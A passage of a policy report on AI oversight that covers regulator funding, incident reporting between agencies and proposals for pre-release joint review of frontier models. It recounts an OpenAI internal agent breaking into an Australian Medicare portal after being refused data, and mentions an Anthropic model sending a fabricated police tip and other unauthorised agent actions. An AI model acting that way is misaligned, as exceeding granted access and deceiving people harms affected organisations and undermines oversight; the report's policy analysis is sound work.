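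Existing regulators can act sooner than a new one, which would need a statute, staff and premises. Ofcom, a merger of five regulators, took over their powers three years after the government proposed it. But existing regulators also need enough money to act quickly. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that the EHRC's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut, and that she wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before doing anything else. A new regulator competing for the same money could slow them further.

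The best argument for a new body is that no British regulator can demand access to a frontier model or stop its release. Ministers could fill that gap with a regulator for frontier models alone, as the Commons committee proposes, and leave loans, scans and job applications to the regulators that already handle them. Those regulators would still need more money and a duty to answer one another in writing, a duty the Oversight Council's members have had since 2010.

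## Passing warnings and incident reports between agencies

Regulators can act only on warnings they receive. A developer or an outside researcher is often the first to find signs that an AI model is dangerous. Someone then has to decide to tell the government, an official has to read the warning, and the warning has to reach an agency with the skill and legal power to act.

A warning may concern a software flaw, an ability that a model turns out to have, or an incident, meaning something harmful or nearly harmful that a model has already done. Governments have had channels for reporting software flaws for decades, but their channels for abilities and incidents are mostly new or still being planned. In September 2026, the Australian government received a short email warning of all three, which took nine days to reach the country's AI Safety Institute.

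### The Medicare breach

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

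The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August. The company was reviewing old test and training runs after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. About a month later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for the public to report security flaws.

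| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | OpenAI | It investigated for about a month |
| 10 September | Nobody; the email arrived unread | |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cybersecurity team | It began checking the claim after the weekend |
| 15 September | Australian Signals Directorate, the cyber intelligence agency | It contacted OpenAI the next day |
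| 17 September | Advisers to Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services | She asked for an urgent meeting |
| 19 September | Prime Minister's office and five other ministers' offices; National Office of Cyber Security; National Cyber Security Coordinator; AI Safety Institute | Services Australia held several discussions with OpenAI |
| By 24 September | The public | The government began a review |

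Services Australia has a cybersecurity centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked this inbox only once a day. They confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September, told the Signals Directorate at 5.26 that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6. The infrequent checks embarrassed the government, but they account for little of the 88 days between the break-in and the shutdown. OpenAI took about 54 days to notice the break-in and about 29 more to send the email, and Services Australia responded in less than six.

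Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the wait and to the use of a public mailbox. OpenAI said it had spent the month after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company later conceded it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI had at least one better opportunity to do so, because the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met its Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, a meeting mentioned in Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI faced a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the inquiry.

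### Where warnings get lost

OpenAI had no obvious place to report that one of its models had misbehaved. The inbox it chose was a reasonable place to report a server vulnerability, and the staff who read the email treated it as that kind of report. They rated the incident's impact "low", which was fair judging by its effect on the portal. But when a model breaks into a government server after another agency has refused it data, the incident is important to an AI safety institute even if the files are of little interest.

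Nothing seems to have triggered an automatic notice to the institute. On 19 September someone in Gallagher's office texted Services Australia's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, to ask whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the flaw. The office suggested involving it on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out Australia's plan for major AI incidents. The plan relies on the general crisis framework, which an incident rated "low" would not obviously activate.

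Marles had asked whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the Australian Federal Police later told parliament that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reports that an older audit by the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency agreed to ten recommendations, according to the ANAO audit. But the auditors were mainly worried about recovery from a major attack, and better backups would not have led anyone to read the email sooner.

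Secrecy can also keep a warning from people who need it. Gallagher's staff worried that OpenAI would publicise the breach first, and McDonald planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Silence makes sense while a vulnerability can still be exploited, but the portal had been offline for three days, and other agencies with similar software could have used the information. Developers also have reasons to keep incidents secret, since a full report may reveal what an unreleased model can do.

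Classification creates a similar problem inside government. If an NSA tester finds that a model is good at attacking hospital equipment, the health department may have no staff cleared to read the finding. Intelligence agencies sometimes write a "tearline" for such cases, a short version at the bottom of a report that they can share with people who have lower clearance or none. An AI evaluator could write one that describes the danger and the recommended precautions but leaves out the method of attack.

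Liability gives a developer a motive to delay reporting, because its report may become evidence against it. A cautious lawyer would want every fact settled before the company wrote to a government. OpenAI did not give liability as a reason for its delay, and the tabled emails do not prove that it was one.

OpenAI's delay was not unusual. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of Mitiga, describes two other delays. An Anthropic model sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and it went undetected for 72 days. Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. The writer counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the true number is above 80. Mitiga sells security services, so the larger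 figure deserves some caution.

### Australia's planned duty to report

On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published 18 recommendations from the government's review and accepted all of them. His department had asked for advice on reporting thresholds, pathways between agencies and the duties of AI firms in the review's *Terms of Reference*. The full review is still secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

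The recommendation on reporting is less firm than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), it says the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Albanese spoke of mandatory reporting as settled, and CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to tell the government immediately. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. A new regulator would enforce it, and the AI Safety Institute would give technical advice.

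Until the bill passes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal duty to report them. They may well mean it, because a company that is alone in disclosing incidents looks worse than competitors that don't.

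Two of the recommendations would give developers opposing incentives about reporting. One asks officials to consider a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. Another asks them to explore protections for those who report, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that a company volunteers about a cyber incident. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman, points out that the announcement left out these protections. The announcement also left open what counts as an incident and how fast "rapidly" is. If the crime becomes law without the protections, developers will have more reason to delay reporting than they had in August.

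### Deadlines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports for developers that have signed it.

| Type of incident | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
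|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer's first report can be incomplete. The developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This addresses OpenAI's explanation for its delay, because a company does not have to finish investigating before it files the first report.

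If the Medicare portal had been European and the AI Office had considered the breach serious, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 16 August instead of 10 September. It is doubtful that the office would have considered it serious, because the agent took no personal data and broke nothing. The Act also may not cover a model that a developer uses only for internal research.

The deadlines also don't cover the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, because they start only when the developer knows about it. OpenAI found the breach only because it went back through billions of runs. A less diligent company would have missed it without breaking any deadline. Regulators therefore need to require monitoring as well as reporting, and to check that developers actually do it.

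Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, many hospitals, power companies and government bodies must also send their national cyber authority an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The developer's report about the same break-in would go to Brussels, so someone still has to connect it with the victim's warning.

### The American channels

Executive Order 14409 gave the US Treasury 30 days, until 2 July 2026, to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry and the operators of critical infrastructure. The Treasury Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Under Section 2(d), the clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for software flaws, check that the flaws are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the patches. Companies take part voluntarily.

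Suppose a bank and an AI developer both use models to search the same payment software, and each reports 200 possible flaws. The clearinghouse could remove the duplicates and false alarms, then tell the software's maker which ten to fix this week. This sorting could soon become valuable because a model can find flaws much faster than engineers can repair them.

But the clearinghouse handles software flaws, and the order doesn't require it to pass on reports of a model's behaviour. It could have helped fix the flaw in a portal like Medicare's without anyone telling CAISI that an agent had broken in. The order also has no rule on whether the NSA may exploit a flaw before the software's maker fixes it. The government already has a process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, and a company that fears its findings will be used in that process may withhold the best ones.

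A separate plan covers incidents. Emil Michael of the Pentagon is to set up a breach-notification protocol for developers for the Super Intelligence Force. The Force's charter also calls for a review of existing channels for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Finishing that review before adding another channel would help. The Pentagon is also an awkward choice to receive the reports, since Anthropic would be reporting its failures to a department that has labelled it a supply-chain risk.

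In mid-October NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents during training and testing. The Mitiga co-founder complains that the guidance is written for developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. He also objects to its definition of a control incident, which leaves out actions that a model takes because an attacker planted instructions in what it was reading. If a reporting law used that definition, a developer would have to work out why its model misbehaved before it knew whether it had to report anything.

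### From finder to defender

People can warn about a dangerous AI capability before any model has caused harm. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues propose a process for sharing these warnings in the United States. It covers capabilities that threaten public safety or security, including some that defenders can also use.

A finder who has evidence of such an ability reports it to a coordinator. Some finders would report because the law required it and others by choice. The coordinator collects the evidence and sends the noteworthy reports to defenders, who analyse the ability further and respond to it. O'Brien and colleagues want this process to give the government and developers an overview of what models can do and as much time as possible to prepare.

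Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a step in growing a virus that only specialists could previously do. The tester reports this to the coordinator and does not have to guess which agencies need the warning. The coordinator asks for the test record and checks whether another developer has reported something similar. It then alerts the Energy Department's laboratories, which can repeat the test, and the health department, which can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders more carefully.

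It is hard to decide which reports are noteworthy. Services Australia made that kind of decision when it rated the Medicare breach "low", judging by the harm it knew how to measure. A coordinator that forwards everything will send defenders more reports than they can handle, but if it forwards only a few, they will all miss whatever it wrongly dismissed. A compromise would be to give every defending agency a short log of all reports, with a right to ask for the details of any of them.

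### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has had to persuade people to report events that only they know about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

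The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares anything. The FAA does not use the reports to punish pilots, except over accidents and crimes. It also waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot filed a report within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years.

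Pilots and other aviation workers have sent in well over a million reports. They benefit from reporting promptly, and they trust the recipient. The ten-day deadline for reporting runs from the date when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. A similar clause for AI would reduce the incentive to avoid looking for problems.

NASA's voluntary reporting system works alongside compulsory accident reports to federal investigators, and AI would need both kinds of reporting too. Its anonymity would be harder to copy. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so the details of a report about an agent that attacked a health portal would practically identify the company that filed it. Regulators would have to rely more on protection from penalties to get companies to report. Confidentiality could still help an engineer whose managers want to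 delay a report, if the law also protected her from dismissal.

### Who should hold the inbox

A regulator is well suited to receive compulsory reports because it can punish developers that don't send them, but that power makes it poorly suited to receive voluntary ones. An evaluator such as CAISI or UK AISI understands models and mostly lacks powers to punish, so its position is closer to NASA's. But an evaluator may not have staff on duty at night, and CAISI's small budget and uncertain reporting lines would make it a risky choice at present.

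A cyber agency is used to emergencies. The Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI a day after hearing about the breach, and could probably have done so on 11 September if the email had gone there. But a cyber agency may treat every incident as a cyber incident. A report about a model that deceived its testers, or gave dangerous advice to patients, could sit in its files as Services Australia's email sat in a mailbox.

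On this evidence, the best arrangement is probably for a cyber agency to receive urgent reports at any hour, with a written duty to send copies to the evaluator and the responsible regulator within a day, whatever impact rating it has given. Voluntary reports of near misses could go to the evaluator. Developers could still use one web form for both kinds of report. The form should send a receipt and alert a second office if nobody opens the report within a few hours, because a failure at a single inbox can also block every report.

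A single database of reports would attract spies and criminals. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security assessments of chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data, but it had to warn the plants of a possible theft. Reports of unpatched flaws and ways around models' safeguards would be worth more to an attacker than most of those assessments.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. In October 2023, before the law passed, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that government agencies would end up holding an up-to-date list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal and intelligence services could misuse. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let the agency that receives a report delay passing it on for security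 reasons.

AI reports could carry less risk if the inbox held only what officials need to choose a recipient: the developer, the affected organisation, the kind of danger and a telephone number. The finder could keep the working attack code or the full test record until a named defender asked for it through a secure channel. OpenAI's email came close to this, describing the flaw in a few paragraphs and offering supporting evidence on request.

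## Proposals for a standing joint review

In a standing joint review, the same agencies would examine every new frontier model before its release, under fixed rules. Incident reports, by contrast, reach officials only after an incident has occurred. The voluntary US review comes closest to a standing joint review, but developers can decline it and its rules are secret. Politicians, companies and campaigners have proposed firmer versions, and they disagree mainly about which agency should be in charge and whether it could block a release.

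### Commerce, Energy or the NSA

In April 2024 four US senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, published a framework for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) reproduces the text. A developer would notify an oversight body before training such a model and would need a licence to release it. Under tiered licences, anyone could download a low-risk model, but only vetted customers could get a riskier one. The body would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, so an agency could not use the licence to address other concerns, such as privacy.

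The senators listed four possible homes for this body: a new committee of agencies modelled on CFIUS, which reviews foreign investment; the Commerce Department; the Energy Department; or a new agency. That December, they and Senator Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. Congress did not pass the bill.

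A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a classified testing programme. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill doesn't require models to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated could release a model even if the tests found serious risks. The sponsors mainly wanted evidence on which Congress could base a permanent system. Any change to the compute threshold would take effect only after both houses approved it in a joint resolution.

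The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would write CAISI into law, keep it in the Commerce Department and authorise $100 million a year, ten times its reported budget, for three years. CAISI's director would have to consult the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on how to test models. The draft was ready on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had persuaded her to accept one.

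Under the draft, private auditors licensed by CAISI would do much of the checking. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one to audit it twice a year. If an auditor discovered between audits that a model was more dangerous than the auditor had reported, it would have seven days to tell CAISI. The developer would then have seven days to respond and another fourteen to tell the auditor what it had done. Developers would not need any agency's approval to release a model.

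The auditors would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering both the probability and the size of the harm. Ministries with different mandates make this comparison differently, and the draft would let a private firm make it on the public's behalf. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the firm would also be immune from claims over losses caused by a model it had audited. CAISI could still revoke the firm's licence, for instance if it lost its independence from the AI industry, submitted a misleading plan or verified a model that proved too dangerous.

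Obernolte also introduced the FRONTIER Act in June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill combines audits with a power for the Commerce Secretary to issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senators were discussing a similar idea in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the proposal would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models.

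MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The bill would give the NSA the decisive role. Commerce would write the rules, and the NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to examine each covered model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

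ControlAI, a campaign group that wants developers to be licensed, advises against this choice. It says legal limits on how defence and intelligence agencies may handle information about Americans would make it hard for them to deal with American companies. It would accept a committee like CFIUS.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that only the Commerce Department could stop a model under the bill, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this rule, since Lutnick took its models off the market in June without a hearing and would have needed a judge's agreement under the bill. The rule would still protect every developer by requiring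 a hearing first.

### Audits that companies arrange themselves

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 keeps the government out of the decision. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers in which a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure managers fix the problems. The text allows that governments might later turn these steps into law, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

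No agency appoints the auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they need not use a common test. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different strictness. Under the accord, the reports also go to the board and not to any agency, so a health department would not learn of a biological danger unless the company chose to disclose it.

Two weeks earlier, a coalition including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen had asked Senate leaders for compulsory audits and government-set standards. In their letter, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they object that companies decide how far voluntary openness goes. Nat Purser, whose institute also wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that models get harder to oversee as they become more powerful, and that their behaviour is also getting harder to explain (*Beyond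 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). A legal duty would give auditors better access to a model, but its behaviour would still be hard to explain.

Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested an arrangement that falls between the accord and a regulator. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, as head of the Super Intelligence Force, could let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for stockbrokers, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI body without such a supervisor would be little stricter than its members wanted, though it could probably update its tests faster than a government department can.

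Plans outside the United States rely more on a new regulator. The Australian government and the British House of Commons committee on business and science both want a regulator advised by a separate AI institute, whereas Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA test models and act on the results.

| Proposal | In charge | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Four senators' framework, 2024 | Four options, including a joint committee | Licence, in tiers |
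| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Energy Department | Bars developers that refuse testing; no pass mark |
| Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | CAISI, with licensed auditors | None beforehand; fines and court orders for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Emergency suspension |
| Gottheimer and Lawler, 2026 | NSA, under Commerce's rules | Release waits for up to 60 days and depends on NSA recommendations |
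| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Commerce | Must ask a judge |
| White House accord, 2026 | The companies | None |
| Self-regulatory organisation, 2026 | Industry, with Clayton's permission | Industry standards |
| Commons committee, 2026 | New British regulator | Can delay or prohibit |
| Australian government, 2026 | New Australian regulator | Reporting duty; bill due in 2027 |

The November elections only somewhat improved the prospects for a compulsory review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so a bill's supporters would have to win over about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would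 override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Congress has its own problem of overlapping authority. Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdictions. Gottheimer's bill already has to go through two committees.

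### One model from notice to decision

The procedure below combines parts of these proposals into a joint review. The panel's five voting members are the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health. Commerce chairs the panel, and CAISI runs the tests but has no vote. Two objections are enough to stop a general release. Choices marked "original", including the membership and the two-objection rule, come from none of the proposals or older procedures. CAISI's role copies that of the Director of National Intelligence on CFIUS.

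| Day | Responsible | Document | If nobody acts | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | Notice with training details, test results and launch plan | The developer may not release the model | Contents: Gottheimer and Lawler. Ban: Hawley and Blumenthal |
| 2 | Commerce | Receipt, with copies to the panel | Deadlines run from the notice anyway | Original |
| 5 | Panel members | Questions for the testers | CAISI runs its standard tests | Consultation: Great American draft. Default: original |
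| 19 | CAISI and an outside laboratory | Test report with margins of error | One 30-day extension, then release | Extension and default: Gottheimer and Lawler. Outside check: adapted from the Great American draft |
| 22 | Each panel member | Signed position with reasons | Silence means no objection, unless the model passed that agency's threshold | Silence rule: export licensing. Exception: original |
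| 24 | Panel | Draft decision and any dissent | Release on day 30 | Committee and tiers of access: 2024 framework. Default: original |
| 29 | President | Ruling on an appeal signed by a department head | The panel's decision stands | Appeal: export licensing, with fewer stages. Default: original |
| 30 | Commerce | Reasoned decision and public summary | No restriction takes effect | Original |
| Six months later | CAISI proposes, panel decides | Review of the threshold | The old threshold stays in force | Regular review: 2024 framework. Interval and default: original |

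Suppose an American company plans to sell a new model called Alder. Homeland Security and Commerce have already recorded their thresholds for a test in which models attack a simulated, lightly defended network. The rule that they must do this before anyone sees a result is original to this proposal. Homeland Security objects if a model takes over the network in more than 20 per cent of attempts, and Commerce objects above 50 per cent. Homeland Security's threshold is lower because it expects more harm from an attack, and less from a delay, than Commerce does.

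Alder takes over the network in seven of CAISI's first 20 attempts, or 35 per cent. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 59 per cent, a range that includes both thresholds. CAISI therefore makes 80 more attempts, which brings the total to 35 takeovers in 100 and narrows the range to between 26 and 45 per cent. The outside laboratory gets a similar result on a network it built itself. Alder's rate is clearly above one threshold and below the other, so further testing would not lead the two departments to agree.

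Homeland Security's objection is automatic because Alder crossed Homeland Security's threshold, and the department can withdraw it only in writing. The health department has no cyber threshold of its own, but it also objects, reporting that hundreds of hospitals use the type of software Alder broke into and need about 90 days to update it. Defense and Commerce do not object. Energy misses the deadline, which counts as no objection because Alder crossed none of its thresholds.

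Because two departments object, the company cannot release Alder to everyone on day 30. Under another original rule, the objecting departments must propose the narrowest restriction that would satisfy them. They ask for 90 days in which only vetted customers may use the model, starting with hospitals and the makers of their software. Commerce writes a dissent proposing 45 days instead. It expects a competitor to release an equally capable model within six weeks, after which the restriction would cost the company sales without protecting anyone.

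The Commerce Secretary signs the appeal on day 25, and the Secretary of Homeland Security replies the next day. The President has both papers and the test report, and on day 29 he chooses a 60-day restriction. He adds that the restriction will end early if CAISI confirms that a model already on sale can do the same.

The public summary states that Alder took over a lightly defended network in about a third of attempts, names the two departments that objected, and includes Commerce's dissent. It gives the restriction's end date and legal basis but leaves out the attack method and the names of the vulnerable products. The company can ask a federal judge to lift the restriction, a rule adapted from Anthropic's draft. That draft requires the government to go to a judge before imposing a restriction, which gives developers more protection but would be slower in an emergency.

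The panel reviews the threshold six months later. A competitor released a similar model in week eight, after most of the hospitals had updated their software. Commerce had correctly predicted that the restriction would soon lose its purpose, but misjudged how soon. Four models on sale can now take over the simulated network in most attempts, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. CAISI proposes a network with active defenders, and the two departments record new thresholds for it. If they had missed the review, the old thresholds would have continued to catch nearly every new model, so Commerce has a good reason to attend.

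### Objections to the design

**It delays useful releases.** UK AISI's February estimate implies that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete grows by about 16 per cent in 30 days and by a third in 60, so a delay of a month or two would hurt a company in a close race. The best reply is that developers can file the notice while they are still preparing the launch, and can release the model if the review misses its deadline. Vetted hospitals would also get the model on the planned launch date. ControlAI suggests charging developers fees, as the FDA does with drug companies, and these could pay for enough testers to meet the deadlines.

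This reply works for major launches but not for updates. Gottheimer's bill also covers substantial modifications, and a company that made one every month would always have a model under review. The panel could exempt changes that barely affect test scores, but someone would have to run the tests to identify those changes. The default would also let a dangerous model through untested during a long government shutdown.

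The strongest department could capture the panel. Commerce chairs it and also promotes exports, but it has only one of five votes and cannot stop two other departments from objecting. It also does not control all the tests, and it must publish its reasons. Under the Great American draft, CAISI's director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which would make them harder for a Commerce Secretary to suppress.

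The panel would have no convincing protection against pressure from the President. He can dismiss the heads of all five departments, so they may all vote as he wants, and he also decides the appeal. A judge would help only against a wrongful restriction, which the developer would have a reason to challenge in court. People endangered by a wrongful release would probably not know that the panel had made a mistake. An independent regulator like the one the Commons committee wants would be harder to pressure, although a government could still replace its leaders or cut its budget.

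**Secrecy hides errors.** The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements under which NIST first tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency. The Great American draft would go further in protecting companies by barring CAISI from publishing the information they share unless they consent, and barring any government from using it to regulate the activity it concerns. A joint review could not work under that clause, because the panel would have to ignore the evidence it gathered. The design drops the clause and relies on the outside laboratory and the public summary to expose mistakes.

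These checks would expose a badly reasoned decision sooner than a bad test. Suppose the panel examined 40 models a year, four of them were dangerous, and it released a tenth of the dangerous ones by mistake. It would then make one such mistake every two and a half years, which is too few to estimate the error rate from the public record. Auditors with security clearances could examine the secret evidence for Congress, but everyone else would have to trust them.

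**Developers can decline or move.** The Hawley-Blumenthal ban would apply to any developer that released a model in American commerce, wherever it was based, so moving abroad would achieve little for one that wanted American customers. A fine of $1 million a day is the minimum under Hawley-Blumenthal and the maximum for each violation under the Great American draft. That comes to $365 million a year, which is 73 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but less than 1 per cent for one that takes in $50 billion. A fine proportional to revenue, as in the EU, would deter large companies better.

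A review before release would not reach a model that its developer used only internally, like the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would reach such a model if officials learned of the danger in time. None of the proposals has a good answer to a foreign developer that publishes its weights and sells nothing in the United States, because it has no American sales to lose and officials would struggle to collect a fine. The agencies can only test that developer's model quickly once it is published, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3, and warn the organisations it could harm.
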